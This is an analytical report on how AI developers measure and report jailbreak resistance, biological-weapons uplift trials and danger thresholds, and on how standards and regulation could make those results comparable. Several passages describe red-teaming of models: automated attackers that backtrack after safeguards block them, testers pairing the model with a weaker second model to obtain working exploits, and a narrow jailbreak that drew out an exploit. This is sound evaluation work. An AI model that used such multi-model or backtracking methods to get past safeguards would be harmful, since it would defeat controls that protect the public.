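Anthropic's grading is deliberately strict. Fable 5.1 sometimes refused a question about illegal drugs but then gave details intended to reduce harm. Anthropic's grader counted many of these replies as failures, even when they discouraged drug use. Another developer might reasonably count them as safe.

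For cybersecurity, Anthropic also reports attacks on the model with its safeguards in place. In an internal test, an automated attacker can call the model up to 400 times per task. The attacker learns when the safeguards have blocked it and can return to an earlier point to try something else. Software then checks whether the attacker achieved its goal. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Anthropic had removed two tasks and added seven since its previous report, so it retested the older models instead of reusing their scores.

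An outside company, Gray Swan, used its own automated attacker to ask for information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use subjects (ones with both good and bad uses). The attacker got useful answers on two dual-use subjects and no harmful ones. The success rate is 1% overall, 2% for dual-use subjects and 0% for harmful ones. If the 100 harmful subjects were a random sample of a larger set, the rate for that set could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

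Human testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1, sent more than 6,500 requests, and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that in all 11 the model had done only work that its policy permits. In four cases the testers obtained a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, but only with help from a second, weaker model.

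The number of successes is 11 if the testers' judgment is enough, four if a success requires a working exploit, and zero if Fable 5.1 has to produce the exploit alone. Anthropic's stricter rule is suited to testing whether the safeguards block what they are supposed to block. But a real attacker can use two models, so the four exploits matter unless the attacker could have managed without Fable 5.1. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, but reports no test of this.

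*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry benchmarking consortium MLCommons, introduces the "Resilience Gap", a measure of jailbreak resistance that subtracts a model's safety under attack from its safety under normal use. A model that falls from 95% safe replies to 75% would have the same gap as one that falls from 60% to 40%, although the second model is much less safe in both conditions. Readers therefore need the two original rates as well as the gap.

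### When a jailbreak counts as serious

Developers and outside testers often disagree about what a jailbreak means. In AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads the safety non-profit FAR.AI, and his co-authors say that laboratories listen to jailbreak reports but contest their severity. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after Anthropic released it in June 2026, and that the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

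A bigger dispute began the same week. Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to a recall. It said its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

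The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. It also described three kinds of jailbreak:

- A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something that is probably harmless but that the safeguards block as a precaution.
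- A narrow harmful jailbreak gets it to do a specific harmful thing.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

Anthropic considers the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then to be minor. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others can check its comparison with weaker models.

Researchers also use "universal" for an attack that applies one fixed template to every request, whatever its success rate. A template that works on 5% of requests would be universal in that sense but far from universal in Anthropic's.

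While the controls were still in force, Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, an AI system that screens the model's inputs and outputs. The company reported that the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. That figure covers a single technique, which the company trained the classifier specifically to stop, so it does not show that the overall attack success rate is below 1%.

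### Four narrower concepts

A taxonomy with a single "attack success rate" concept would put most of these results under the same name. The four narrower concepts below are invented examples of what it could use instead.

| Concept | Definition | Main context fields |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to plain requests | Share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply on one attempt, without an attack | Requests, success rule, grader, safeguards |
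| Attack success within *k* attempts | Share of harmful requests on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds | The same fields, plus the attack and the number of attempts |
| Expert search time | Hours that testers spent looking for a universal jailbreak, up to the first one or the end of the test | Testers' skills and access, task list, definition of "universal" |
| Jailbreak severity | Rating of one confirmed jailbreak on a stated scale | Scale, date, tools used for comparison |

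Anthropic could file two facts for Fable 5.1 under the first concept: 5.33% through the API and 0.47% on claude.ai. Nguyen and colleagues could file 24% for Vicuna and 0% for Llama 2, using the Qwen3 grader. Software could compare facts within each report, but it shouldn't rank Fable 5.1 against Vicuna, because the requests and the graders differ.

The second concept would suit most academic studies and would have a general-special link to the broader "attack success rate". Maple and colleagues could use it to file two facts for Mistral-7B, 100% with 36 attempts and 81% with one attempt. The 81% would need a note that they chose this version after seeing the results. Their average over versions would need a separate concept.

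Gray Swan's result almost fits, but the system card doesn't give the number of attempts per question. Anthropic's automated attacker has a stated limit of 400 calls, but each call can build on the last, so this isn't the same as 400 independent attempts. A taxonomy would need to distinguish independent attempts from steps in one long attack.

Trajectory Labs' 74 hours would fit the third concept, with a second fact recording that the testers found no universal jailbreak. Without that second fact, a reader could think they found one after 74 hours. If the chance of finding one is the same every hour, 74 hours without success rules out only average search times below about 25 hours, at 95% confidence. The "thousands of hours" for Fable 5 would be much stronger evidence, but the phrase isn't a number and the total combines groups with different skills and access. "Universal" would also need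 a testable definition, such as a minimum share of a published list of tasks.

For the fourth concept, Anthropic has proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from 0 to 4, on which each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools (capability gain)
- how many different tasks it works on
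- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

The four scores determine a minimum level. Assessors may raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Two assessors could agree on all four scores and still publish different levels, so a taxonomy should record the calculated minimum and the final level as separate facts.

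The rating also depends on the date, because capability gain, which Anthropic also calls "uplift", depends on what attackers could do without the model. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have received a higher rating if the model had found it then, when no other tool could. The same finding today would be rated zero because ordinary scanners detect the vulnerability.

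## Why "uplift" and danger thresholds differ between developers

Developers judge a model's help with biological and chemical weapons against what people could do without it, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example. A model that recites a textbook adds little danger if anyone can read the textbook. Developers therefore try to measure uplift, the gain over a stated alternative such as an internet search.

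Most developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. The thresholds for biology and chemistry usually describe uplift, meaning some amount of help to some group of people. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with a safety framework. A taxonomy could easily include a number called "uplift" and a yes-or-no entry called "threshold reached", but developers would mean different things by both.

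### One result, several sizes

Suppose 100 people attempt a task with only the internet, and 25 succeed. Another 100 people also have an AI model, and 40 of them succeed. If $p_0$ is the success rate without the model and $p_1$ the rate with it, there are three common ways to state the uplift:

$$p_1 - p_0 = 0.15, \qquad \frac{p_1}{p_0} = 1.6, \qquad \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)} = \frac{0.40/0.60}{0.25/0.75} = 2.0.$$

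The model adds 15 percentage points to the success rate, makes success 1.6 times as likely and doubles the odds, meaning the number of successes per failure. It also cuts the failure rate by a fifth, from 75% to 60%.

The choice of measure can also change which of two results looks worse. On a harder task, 1% of people might succeed without the model and 4% with it. The ratio is 4, far above 1.6, but the difference is only 3 points, compared with 15 on the easier task. If 1,000 people try each task, the model produces 30 extra successes on the harder one and 150 on the easier one, so the difference is closer to the amount of harm. The ratio is more useful to someone who expects real attackers to have a much lower success rate without the model than the people in a trial, but they have to assume that the ratio would be the same for both groups.

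A taxonomy could have a separate concept for each measure. It would be simpler to require the number of participants and the number of successes in each group, because software can calculate every measure from those four counts.

### What the comparison group can use

The counts don't help much unless the reader knows what the comparison group had access to. "Internet only" used to be a clear description, but search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and many websites offer a chatbot.

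If 25% of people succeed at a task without AI, 38% with a rival's model and 40% with a new model, the new model's uplift is 15 percentage points over no AI and 2 points over the rival. The 2 points are a fair estimate of what the release adds to the existing danger. But if every developer measures against the others' latest models, each can report a small uplift while the total uplift over no AI keeps growing.

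Measuring against a fixed date avoids this. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A model that matched the best chatbot of 2023 would provide no uplift by Anthropic's standard but could provide some by OpenAI's.

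No trial can reproduce either year exactly, because a control group in 2026 searches an internet that includes pages written since then. Blocking all AI doesn't recreate 2023, when people already had chatbots.

### A laboratory trial with novices

By early 2025, AI models were beating biologists on written tests. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use that knowledge to succeed at laboratory work.

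In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 participants, chosen at random, internet access and the leading AI models of the time, and gave the other 76 only internet access. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the laboratory work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no instructions. The people judging the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

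The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four did so with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −9 to +6 points. Although both figures come from the same nine successes, the ratio's interval allows for AI more than doubling the success rate, while the difference's interval suggests that AI adds at most about 6 points.

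The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells, at a rate of 68.8% against 55.3%. That is a gain of 14 points, a ratio of 1.25 or an odds ratio of 1.8. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it when the researchers left out 25 participants who had quit or missed too many sessions. Leaving them out raised the rates to 79.7% and 62.5%. An uplift fact therefore needs a field for who counts as a participant.

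After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success on a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Someone could file either 0.79 or 1.42 as "the uplift" from this trial, even though 0.79 suggests that AI hurts and 1.42 suggests that it helps. The 0.79 figure is the better headline result because the researchers chose that measure in advance. The 1.42 figure uses more of the evidence, but it estimates the effect on a hypothetical average task.

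The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked and finished the cell task about six days sooner. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

### The same novices at a computer

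A second trial from the same month found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology questions and design problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one task each, either with AI or without it. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

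It isn't clear whether the 4.16 is a ratio of accuracies or an odds ratio. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold improvement on one test as the most extreme case, so an overall ratio of accuracies should be lower than that. An odds ratio would explain the figure. If a group gets 25% of its answers right without AI, multiplying its accuracy by 4.16 would give an impossible score of 104%, while an odds ratio of 4.16 would give 58%, or 2.3 times its original accuracy.

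Safeguards were on in this trial, but almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. Hong's group used models without safety classifiers. A trial with safeguards on measures the help an ordinary customer could get, while a trial with them off measures the help available to someone who bypassed them or stole the model. A developer needs both figures, labeled separately.

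### Anthropic's trials with biologists

Anthropic's trials address a different danger, that a model could help people who already know biology. In the main trial for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Experts had identified 18 mistakes that would each make the protocol fail. Anthropic set its threshold for notable ability at an average of fewer than 1.8 of these mistakes.

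The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a control group of six with only the internet. But nobody in any group wrote a complete protocol, so the uplift in success rate is zero percentage points and the ratio of success rates is undefined. Mythos Preview users still made about a third fewer critical mistakes than Opus 4.6 users. Fewer mistakes make a protocol easier to repair, so the improvement is real, even though it didn't enable anyone in the study to complete one.

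Claude Opus 4.5, a still older model, did better in its own trial than Opus 4.6, with an average of 5.6 mistakes. Its users had four days to spend their 16 hours, while users of the other models had three. Anthropic warns that differences like this may have affected the results. If a taxonomy had no field for the number of days, readers would see only that the newer model gave less help.

Even within the same system card, "uplift trial" can mean different things. In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario, and outside experts judged the plans. Anthropic describes no control group for this trial. The graders compared the results with those from earlier models and found them similar. This may be useful evidence, but it would not fit a format that requires success rates for two groups.

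The table puts the three trials that had control groups side by side.

| Field | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices | 28 biologists with PhD-level training |
| Comparison | Internet, with AI blocked | Internet, with AI forbidden | Internet only (six people) |
| Models | Several, from three companies | Several, from various companies | Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 |
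| Task | Laboratory work | Questions and design problems | A written protocol |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours per task | 16 hours over three days |
| Measure | Completing three core tasks | Accuracy | Critical mistakes, out of 18 |
| Safeguards | Classifiers off | On | Removed from Mythos Preview |
| Result | Ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) | 4.3 mistakes, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |

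The trials by Hong's and Zhang's groups are the most similar. Both studied beginners, used models from 2025 and did not let the comparison group use AI. AI may well help much more with written problems than with laboratory work, but the trials also differ in length, safeguards and scoring, so the gap between 0.79 and 4.16 can't be attributed to the laboratory alone.

Small groups add to the problem, because one unusually good biologist in a control group of six can noticeably change the average. As in jailbreak tests, graders' mistakes can also shift the result, especially if a grader finds polished AI-assisted writing more convincing.

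### Tests used in place of trials

Anthropic calls uplift trials a "high-effort" form of investigation and may omit them for models that don't push the frontier. In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the biological and chemical results come from automated tests, expert red teaming and a team exercise, none of which compares people with and without access to the model.

One of the automated tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions often include images. Experts average 22.1% on it, and recent Claude models score more than twice that. But a test score measures what the model knows, and users may not be able to draw on all of that knowledge. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat the beginners who were using them. Hong's group chose its models for their results on biology tests, but its participants still completed no more of the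 core work.

Anthropic had also updated its version of the virology test by September, and gives scores from both versions for two older models:

| Model | Old version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The models' ranking changes, though Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. They probably don't matter for a decision about safeguards, since every score is far above the experts' average, but they would matter to anyone who used the test to rank models by danger.

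In other automated tests, a model must complete longer tasks with software tools. On two of these, Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 in April, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 in September.

Sometimes the label for a bad result changes meaning. One test measures whether a model could get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. In April, Anthropic's "high concern" level required a model to defeat all the screening methods for at least one of ten pathogens. By September, the model had to meet every criterion for all ten pathogens on all methods. A field that recorded only "high concern: no" would hide how much harder the threshold had become to reach. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that the scores reflect designs that would work.

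In expert red teaming, specialists work with the model on a dangerous scenario and rate its uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 means no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means its insights are comparable to a world-leading expert's. The experts only imagine the alternative to using the model, and that alternative changes from a web search at the low end of the scale to a human adviser at the high end.

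Experts can also disagree. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it a 0. The median is 3 and the mean is 2. When only three experts rate a model, a report should give all three ratings.

The team exercise measured substitution, meaning whether a model can replace rare expertise. Five teams, each with a biologist and a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included experts on plant disease, and all five had the model. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from experts. This suggests the model closed most of the gap between generalists and experts on this task. The exercise didn't measure how large the gap was to begin with, because no team worked without the model.

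### Ruling a danger out and showing that it exists

These tests are better at ruling a danger out than at showing that it exists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting that is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A model that scores below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, almost certainly lacks expert ability, but one that scores higher might have it, so the developer needs to run further tests.

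Suppose 99% of dangerous models would pass an easy test, but so would 90% of harmless ones. Failing the test is strong evidence that a model is harmless, because it cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a tenth of what they were (0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1). Passing is almost no evidence of danger, because it raises those odds by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1.

Better models have made such tests less useful. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview had saturated many of its most objective tests, so it had to rely more on expert judgment. Its system cards now emphasize the terms "rule in" and "rule out" less.

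Showing that a danger exists would take a hard test that harmless models almost never pass. The most convincing test would have people try to make a weapon, which no responsible laboratory would allow. Researchers therefore use safer substitutes, and critics can always argue that success with a substitute doesn't show that someone could make the weapon.

A taxonomy could give each result two optional fields: a score below which the developer considers the danger absent and a score above which it considers the danger present. Many results would have only the first.

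### Three developers' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons of this kind. According to the footnotes, CB-2 concerns weapons at least as harmful as COVID-19 and a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs.

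OpenAI's lower threshold, High, also concerns beginners with a basic technical background. A model reaches it if it gives them meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The next threshold, Critical, covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework is still the basis of its approach.

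Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version of its framework, the level for this kind of risk covers uplift to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale, judged in reference scenarios. The April version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

The lower thresholds sound similar but cover different people. Anthropic and OpenAI define the user by education, while Google DeepMind defines the user by resources. An unemployed virologist with little money would fit Google DeepMind's definition but not the other two, which describe beginners.

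The developers' thresholds also require different amounts of help. Anthropic doesn't put a number on "significantly". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's thresholds, points out that it is unclear whether High means enabling 0.01% of novices or 100%. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, so its evaluators need a rough estimate of how many people would try to cause that harm.

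Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, and 1,000 beginners try. The model has hardly "enabled" any particular beginner, since 99.8% still fail. But it adds one expected success, which could be a disaster. Developers who agree on every fact in the report might reasonably place the model below the threshold if they consider its effect on an individual, or above it if they consider expected harm.

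### Why "yes" and "no" aren't comparable

A "threshold reached" entry in an AI taxonomy would record only the last step of a long judgment and discard everything that went into it. The entry looks simple because its value is true or false, it needs no unit, and software can check it instantly.

The summary of Anthropic's September card states that the company judges Mythos 5.1 to have CB-1 capabilities. Later, Anthropic explains that it is difficult to be fully confident, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having them. After the automated tests, it concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. The file would record all three statements as "true", although the last two describe a precaution.

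A developer that already has the safeguards a threshold requires has little to lose by reporting, as a precaution, that its model has crossed it. Anthropic says that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold in such cases. A developer without those safeguards would have to build them or delay a release, so it has more reason to look for evidence that its model is below the threshold. Two models with equal abilities could therefore get different entries because only one developer already had the safeguards.

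Sometimes a developer can't say whether a model has reached a danger threshold. OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that a model had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In a true-or-false field, the company would have to claim more than it knows.

A developer can also change its threshold between evaluations. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic revised CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, on 26 May 2026. Before then, CB-2 covered models that could "significantly help" capable teams make weapons far more harmful than COVID-19. In April, Anthropic admitted that on "a very literal reading" many models already did this, because they made such teams generally more productive. It had meant something closer to the help a team would get from constant access to a world-leading expert.

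The revision requires a model to replace a rare specialist, where the earlier wording required it only to help a team. It also reduces the required harm from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable or worse. Anthropic was therefore answering different questions when it answered "no" for Mythos Preview in April and for Mythos 5.1 in September, though a chart of the two entries would show no change. The new wording alone could have changed the verdict on some models.

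An AI taxonomy could replace true or false with a short list of permitted answers. This one is an invented example:

- Evidence rules it out
- Judged not reached
- Cannot rule out
- Treated as reached, as a precaution
- Evidence shows it

The context would need to record the developer, the version of the threshold's wording, the date used for comparison, and whether the judgment assumes working safeguards. Software could then track one developer's answers for as long as the wording stayed the same. It still shouldn't rank Anthropic's "judged not reached" against OpenAI's, because the two companies would be judging different things.

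### STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to improve the reporting behind such judgments. It is a checklist for chemical and biological tests in system cards, written with advice from 23 experts in government, industry, universities and non-profits. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

| Group | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Who might misuse the model and how; which scores would rule the danger in or out; a sample question |
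| Test and grading | Number of questions; how graders worked and how well they agreed |
| Getting the best from the model | Exact model version; which safeguards were on; prompts and tools |
| Model performance | Average or best score; uncertainty; number of runs |
| Comparison | Who the human participants were and how they scored, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | Overall conclusion; what evidence would overturn it; disagreements among reviewers |

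A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise. To earn the full point for score ranges, for example, a developer must give the ranges, justify them and state whether it set them before or after the test. No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. A test with an AI grader skips the three criteria about human graders, and a test with a human comparison skips the two about why there isn't one, so a test with both has 23 criteria to meet.

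The information has to be in the report itself. A developer gets no credit for describing a test in an earlier paper, because readers should be able to find the evidence in one place. The developer can leave out dangerous details if it gives them to an independent body, which then confirms this in the report.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* compares three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but all were weak on sample questions and on how the testers got the best performance from the model. STREAM didn't exist when the companies wrote these reports, so the gaps reflect ordinary practice, not a failure to comply.

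Anthropic's 2026 cards would do well on some of STREAM's criteria. They name the threat each test relates to, give the scores Anthropic would consider notable and state when testers used a version without safeguards. But they refer readers to earlier cards for the details of several automated tests, which STREAM doesn't accept. STREAM also calls for the ordinary performance statistics to be representative, while Anthropic often reports the highest score from several versions of a model. Reporting the highest score is sensible for a safety test, because underestimating the model is worse than overestimating it, but a reader can't compare that score with another developer's average.

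STREAM is the closest thing to a list of required context fields for dangerous-capability tests, and most of its criteria would translate easily into a taxonomy. Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, instead accept partial records and flag the gaps. A strict checklist like STREAM gives developers a reason to fill in the fields, but a permissive format can include reports from developers who never agreed to it.

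McCaslin and colleagues deliberately left the definitions in STREAM open. Under STREAM, a report should state which capability a test measures and what score would indicate danger, but STREAM doesn't list the capabilities or set the score. A report can meet every criterion even if the test is badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to find the flaws. Two developers could both get full marks even if one used "novice" to mean an arts student and the other used it to mean a biology graduate.

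The first version also covers only benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues add preliminary advice on uplift trials in an appendix, but warn that meeting the 28 criteria isn't enough for a trial or for red teaming. A trial needs fields that a benchmark doesn't, such as how participants joined each group, how many dropped out and whether anyone in the control group used AI anyway. In Hong's trial, four of the 76 people in the control group reported using it.

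### Should everyone use the same definitions?

A good argument for letting developers keep their own thresholds is that their models are available to different people. A company that sells to anyone with a credit card has more reason to worry about beginners than one that serves only vetted laboratories. The sample threat in STREAM is a small group of beginners with about $15,000, while Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars. If regulators picked one of these as the standard definition, developers would have less reason to test for the other.

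Early definitions are also likely to be wrong. Anthropic found a flaw in its own CB-2 wording and replaced it within weeks. If every developer had adopted the April wording, a committee would have had to negotiate the correction, and many models might have crossed a threshold that nobody intended. Anthropic also argues that AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

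Variety in testing also has benefits, because policymakers are better off knowing the results of both computer-based and laboratory trials. The models of 2025 would have looked like a large danger in the hands of beginners if the only accepted evidence had been a computer-based trial like Zhang's, and a small one if it had been a laboratory trial like Hong's.

The drawback is that each developer chooses its own threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that "one actor's view of what constitutes good risk assessment" may be very different from another's. A company under commercial pressure could define "significant help" so that its next model falls just short of it, and outsiders would have no common measure for challenging that definition.

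Most of the arguments for variety apply to thresholds, not measurements. Developers who fear different attackers can still report the same facts about a trial: who took part, what the comparison group could use, how long people had and how many succeeded. They could also break each threshold into shared parts, such as the user's education and resources, the kind of weapon, the comparison date and the amount of help. This would work like the European anchoring rule for company accounts. The thresholds would still differ, but readers could see where without comparing footnotes.

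A common reference trial would go further by testing every model under the same conditions, as ARC Prize's Standard harness does. But Hong's trial took 153 people and eight weeks, and developers now release models every few weeks, so most models would be out of date before their results arrived. A faster, smaller common test would have to be one of the stand-ins, which have the weaknesses that made people want trials.

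Biology may be one of the easier areas in which to define shared thresholds. McCaslin and colleagues chose it partly because developers seem to agree more about its thresholds than about those for most other dangers.

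## Who could fix the definitions and check the reports

Even where developers nearly agree on a threshold, someone has to write the definition, make companies report against it and check what they file. American accounting has a separate institution for each job. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the definitions, the SEC makes companies file, and audit firms check the accounts. A 2002 law created a body to inspect the audit firms. It also required listed companies to fund the FASB through a fee, so a company that dislikes a draft rule can't threaten to withhold donations.

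The FASB also maintains the American taxonomy and releases a new version every year. When it retires a concept, it marks the entry as deprecated but keeps it in the list for a while so that companies have time to switch.

The AI field has draft guides to good testing, several new reporting laws and a few outside evaluators. But the laws don't refer to shared definitions of test results, and the evaluators have no agreed rules to check a developer's claims against.

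### Drafts of a rulebook

The closest American text is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST released it as an initial public draft in January 2026, took comments until 31 March, and does not appear to have published a final version. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. It also has a glossary, and NIST asked readers which other terms the field should standardise. A taxonomy could start from such a list. But the guidance is voluntary, and a glossary of testing terms would not define what counts as a harmful reply, for example.

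The NAAIMES guide is narrower, since it leaves out the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, presents findings on how reliable AI agents are. Someone would also have to define reliability before anyone could tag it.

International standards bodies have done little on measurement so far. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) cites NIST's finding that relatively few projects in the main AI committee of ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, have focused on measurement. NIST tries to speed up standards development with "zero drafts", early texts that standards bodies can develop further. Its *Outline* for a zero draft on AI testing proposes a general framework with a map of concepts, and puts specific test methods in an appendix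 because they are so varied and some are immature. That is sensible for a standard that has to last, but a taxonomy of results would need those specific methods.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act, mainly for uses the law treats as high-risk, such as hiring software. IEEE, the engineers' association, has a project, P3123, on AI terminology and data formats. That combination resembles a taxonomy, but general definitions of AI terms would help more with context fields, such as "model version", than with a concept like "attack success".

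### Reporting duties without a common measure

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers of the most capable models a way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a model report before release, covering their evaluations, risk judgments and safeguards. The report must include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which would let an official check the grader's work. The code has a form for basic facts such as the model's size and the computing power used in training, but none for test results. Each developer also defines its own risk tiers.

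California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law counts a single incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but it lets each developer set its own thresholds for the model abilities that could cause one. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also rely on frameworks that the companies write.

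The White House accord is a voluntary agreement that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In December, the companies set dates for these. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies promised to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls by 31 January 2027, but the White House's wording doesn't require all six to adopt the same minimum.

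| Rule | What the developer produces | Shared metric or format for test results |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Model report for the AI Office | None |
| California SB 53 | Public safety framework and risk summaries | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Public safety framework and incident reports | None apparent |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Safety framework, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | None apparent |
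| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board review | None announced; control standards due 31 January 2027 |

These rules could still help a taxonomy spread. SB 53 requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they take account of national and international standards. If NIST published final definitions, developers in California would have to explain whether and how they used them. The EU's AI Office already receives model reports, so it could go further by asking developers to present part of each report in a common format.

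### Auditors without accounting rules

An auditor of company accounts states whether they give a fair picture under a named set of accounting rules, but an AI auditor has no such rules to name. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the White House accord, calls for rules for the auditors themselves, partly to protect careful firms from cheaper ones that do the job badly. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the companies agreed in December on a date for hiring the auditors, but not on a deadline for them to finish their work.

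Auditors would need claims to check, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could verify or disprove. Cotra, who has worked on investigations by METR, would rather have evaluators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies.

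Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes claims that are very different from XBRL facts. Its section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, includes claims such as "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". A taxonomy could at least tie such words to probabilities, as the UN's climate panel does when it uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%. An agreed scale would make the claims easier to compare, but it wouldn't make them easier to prove.

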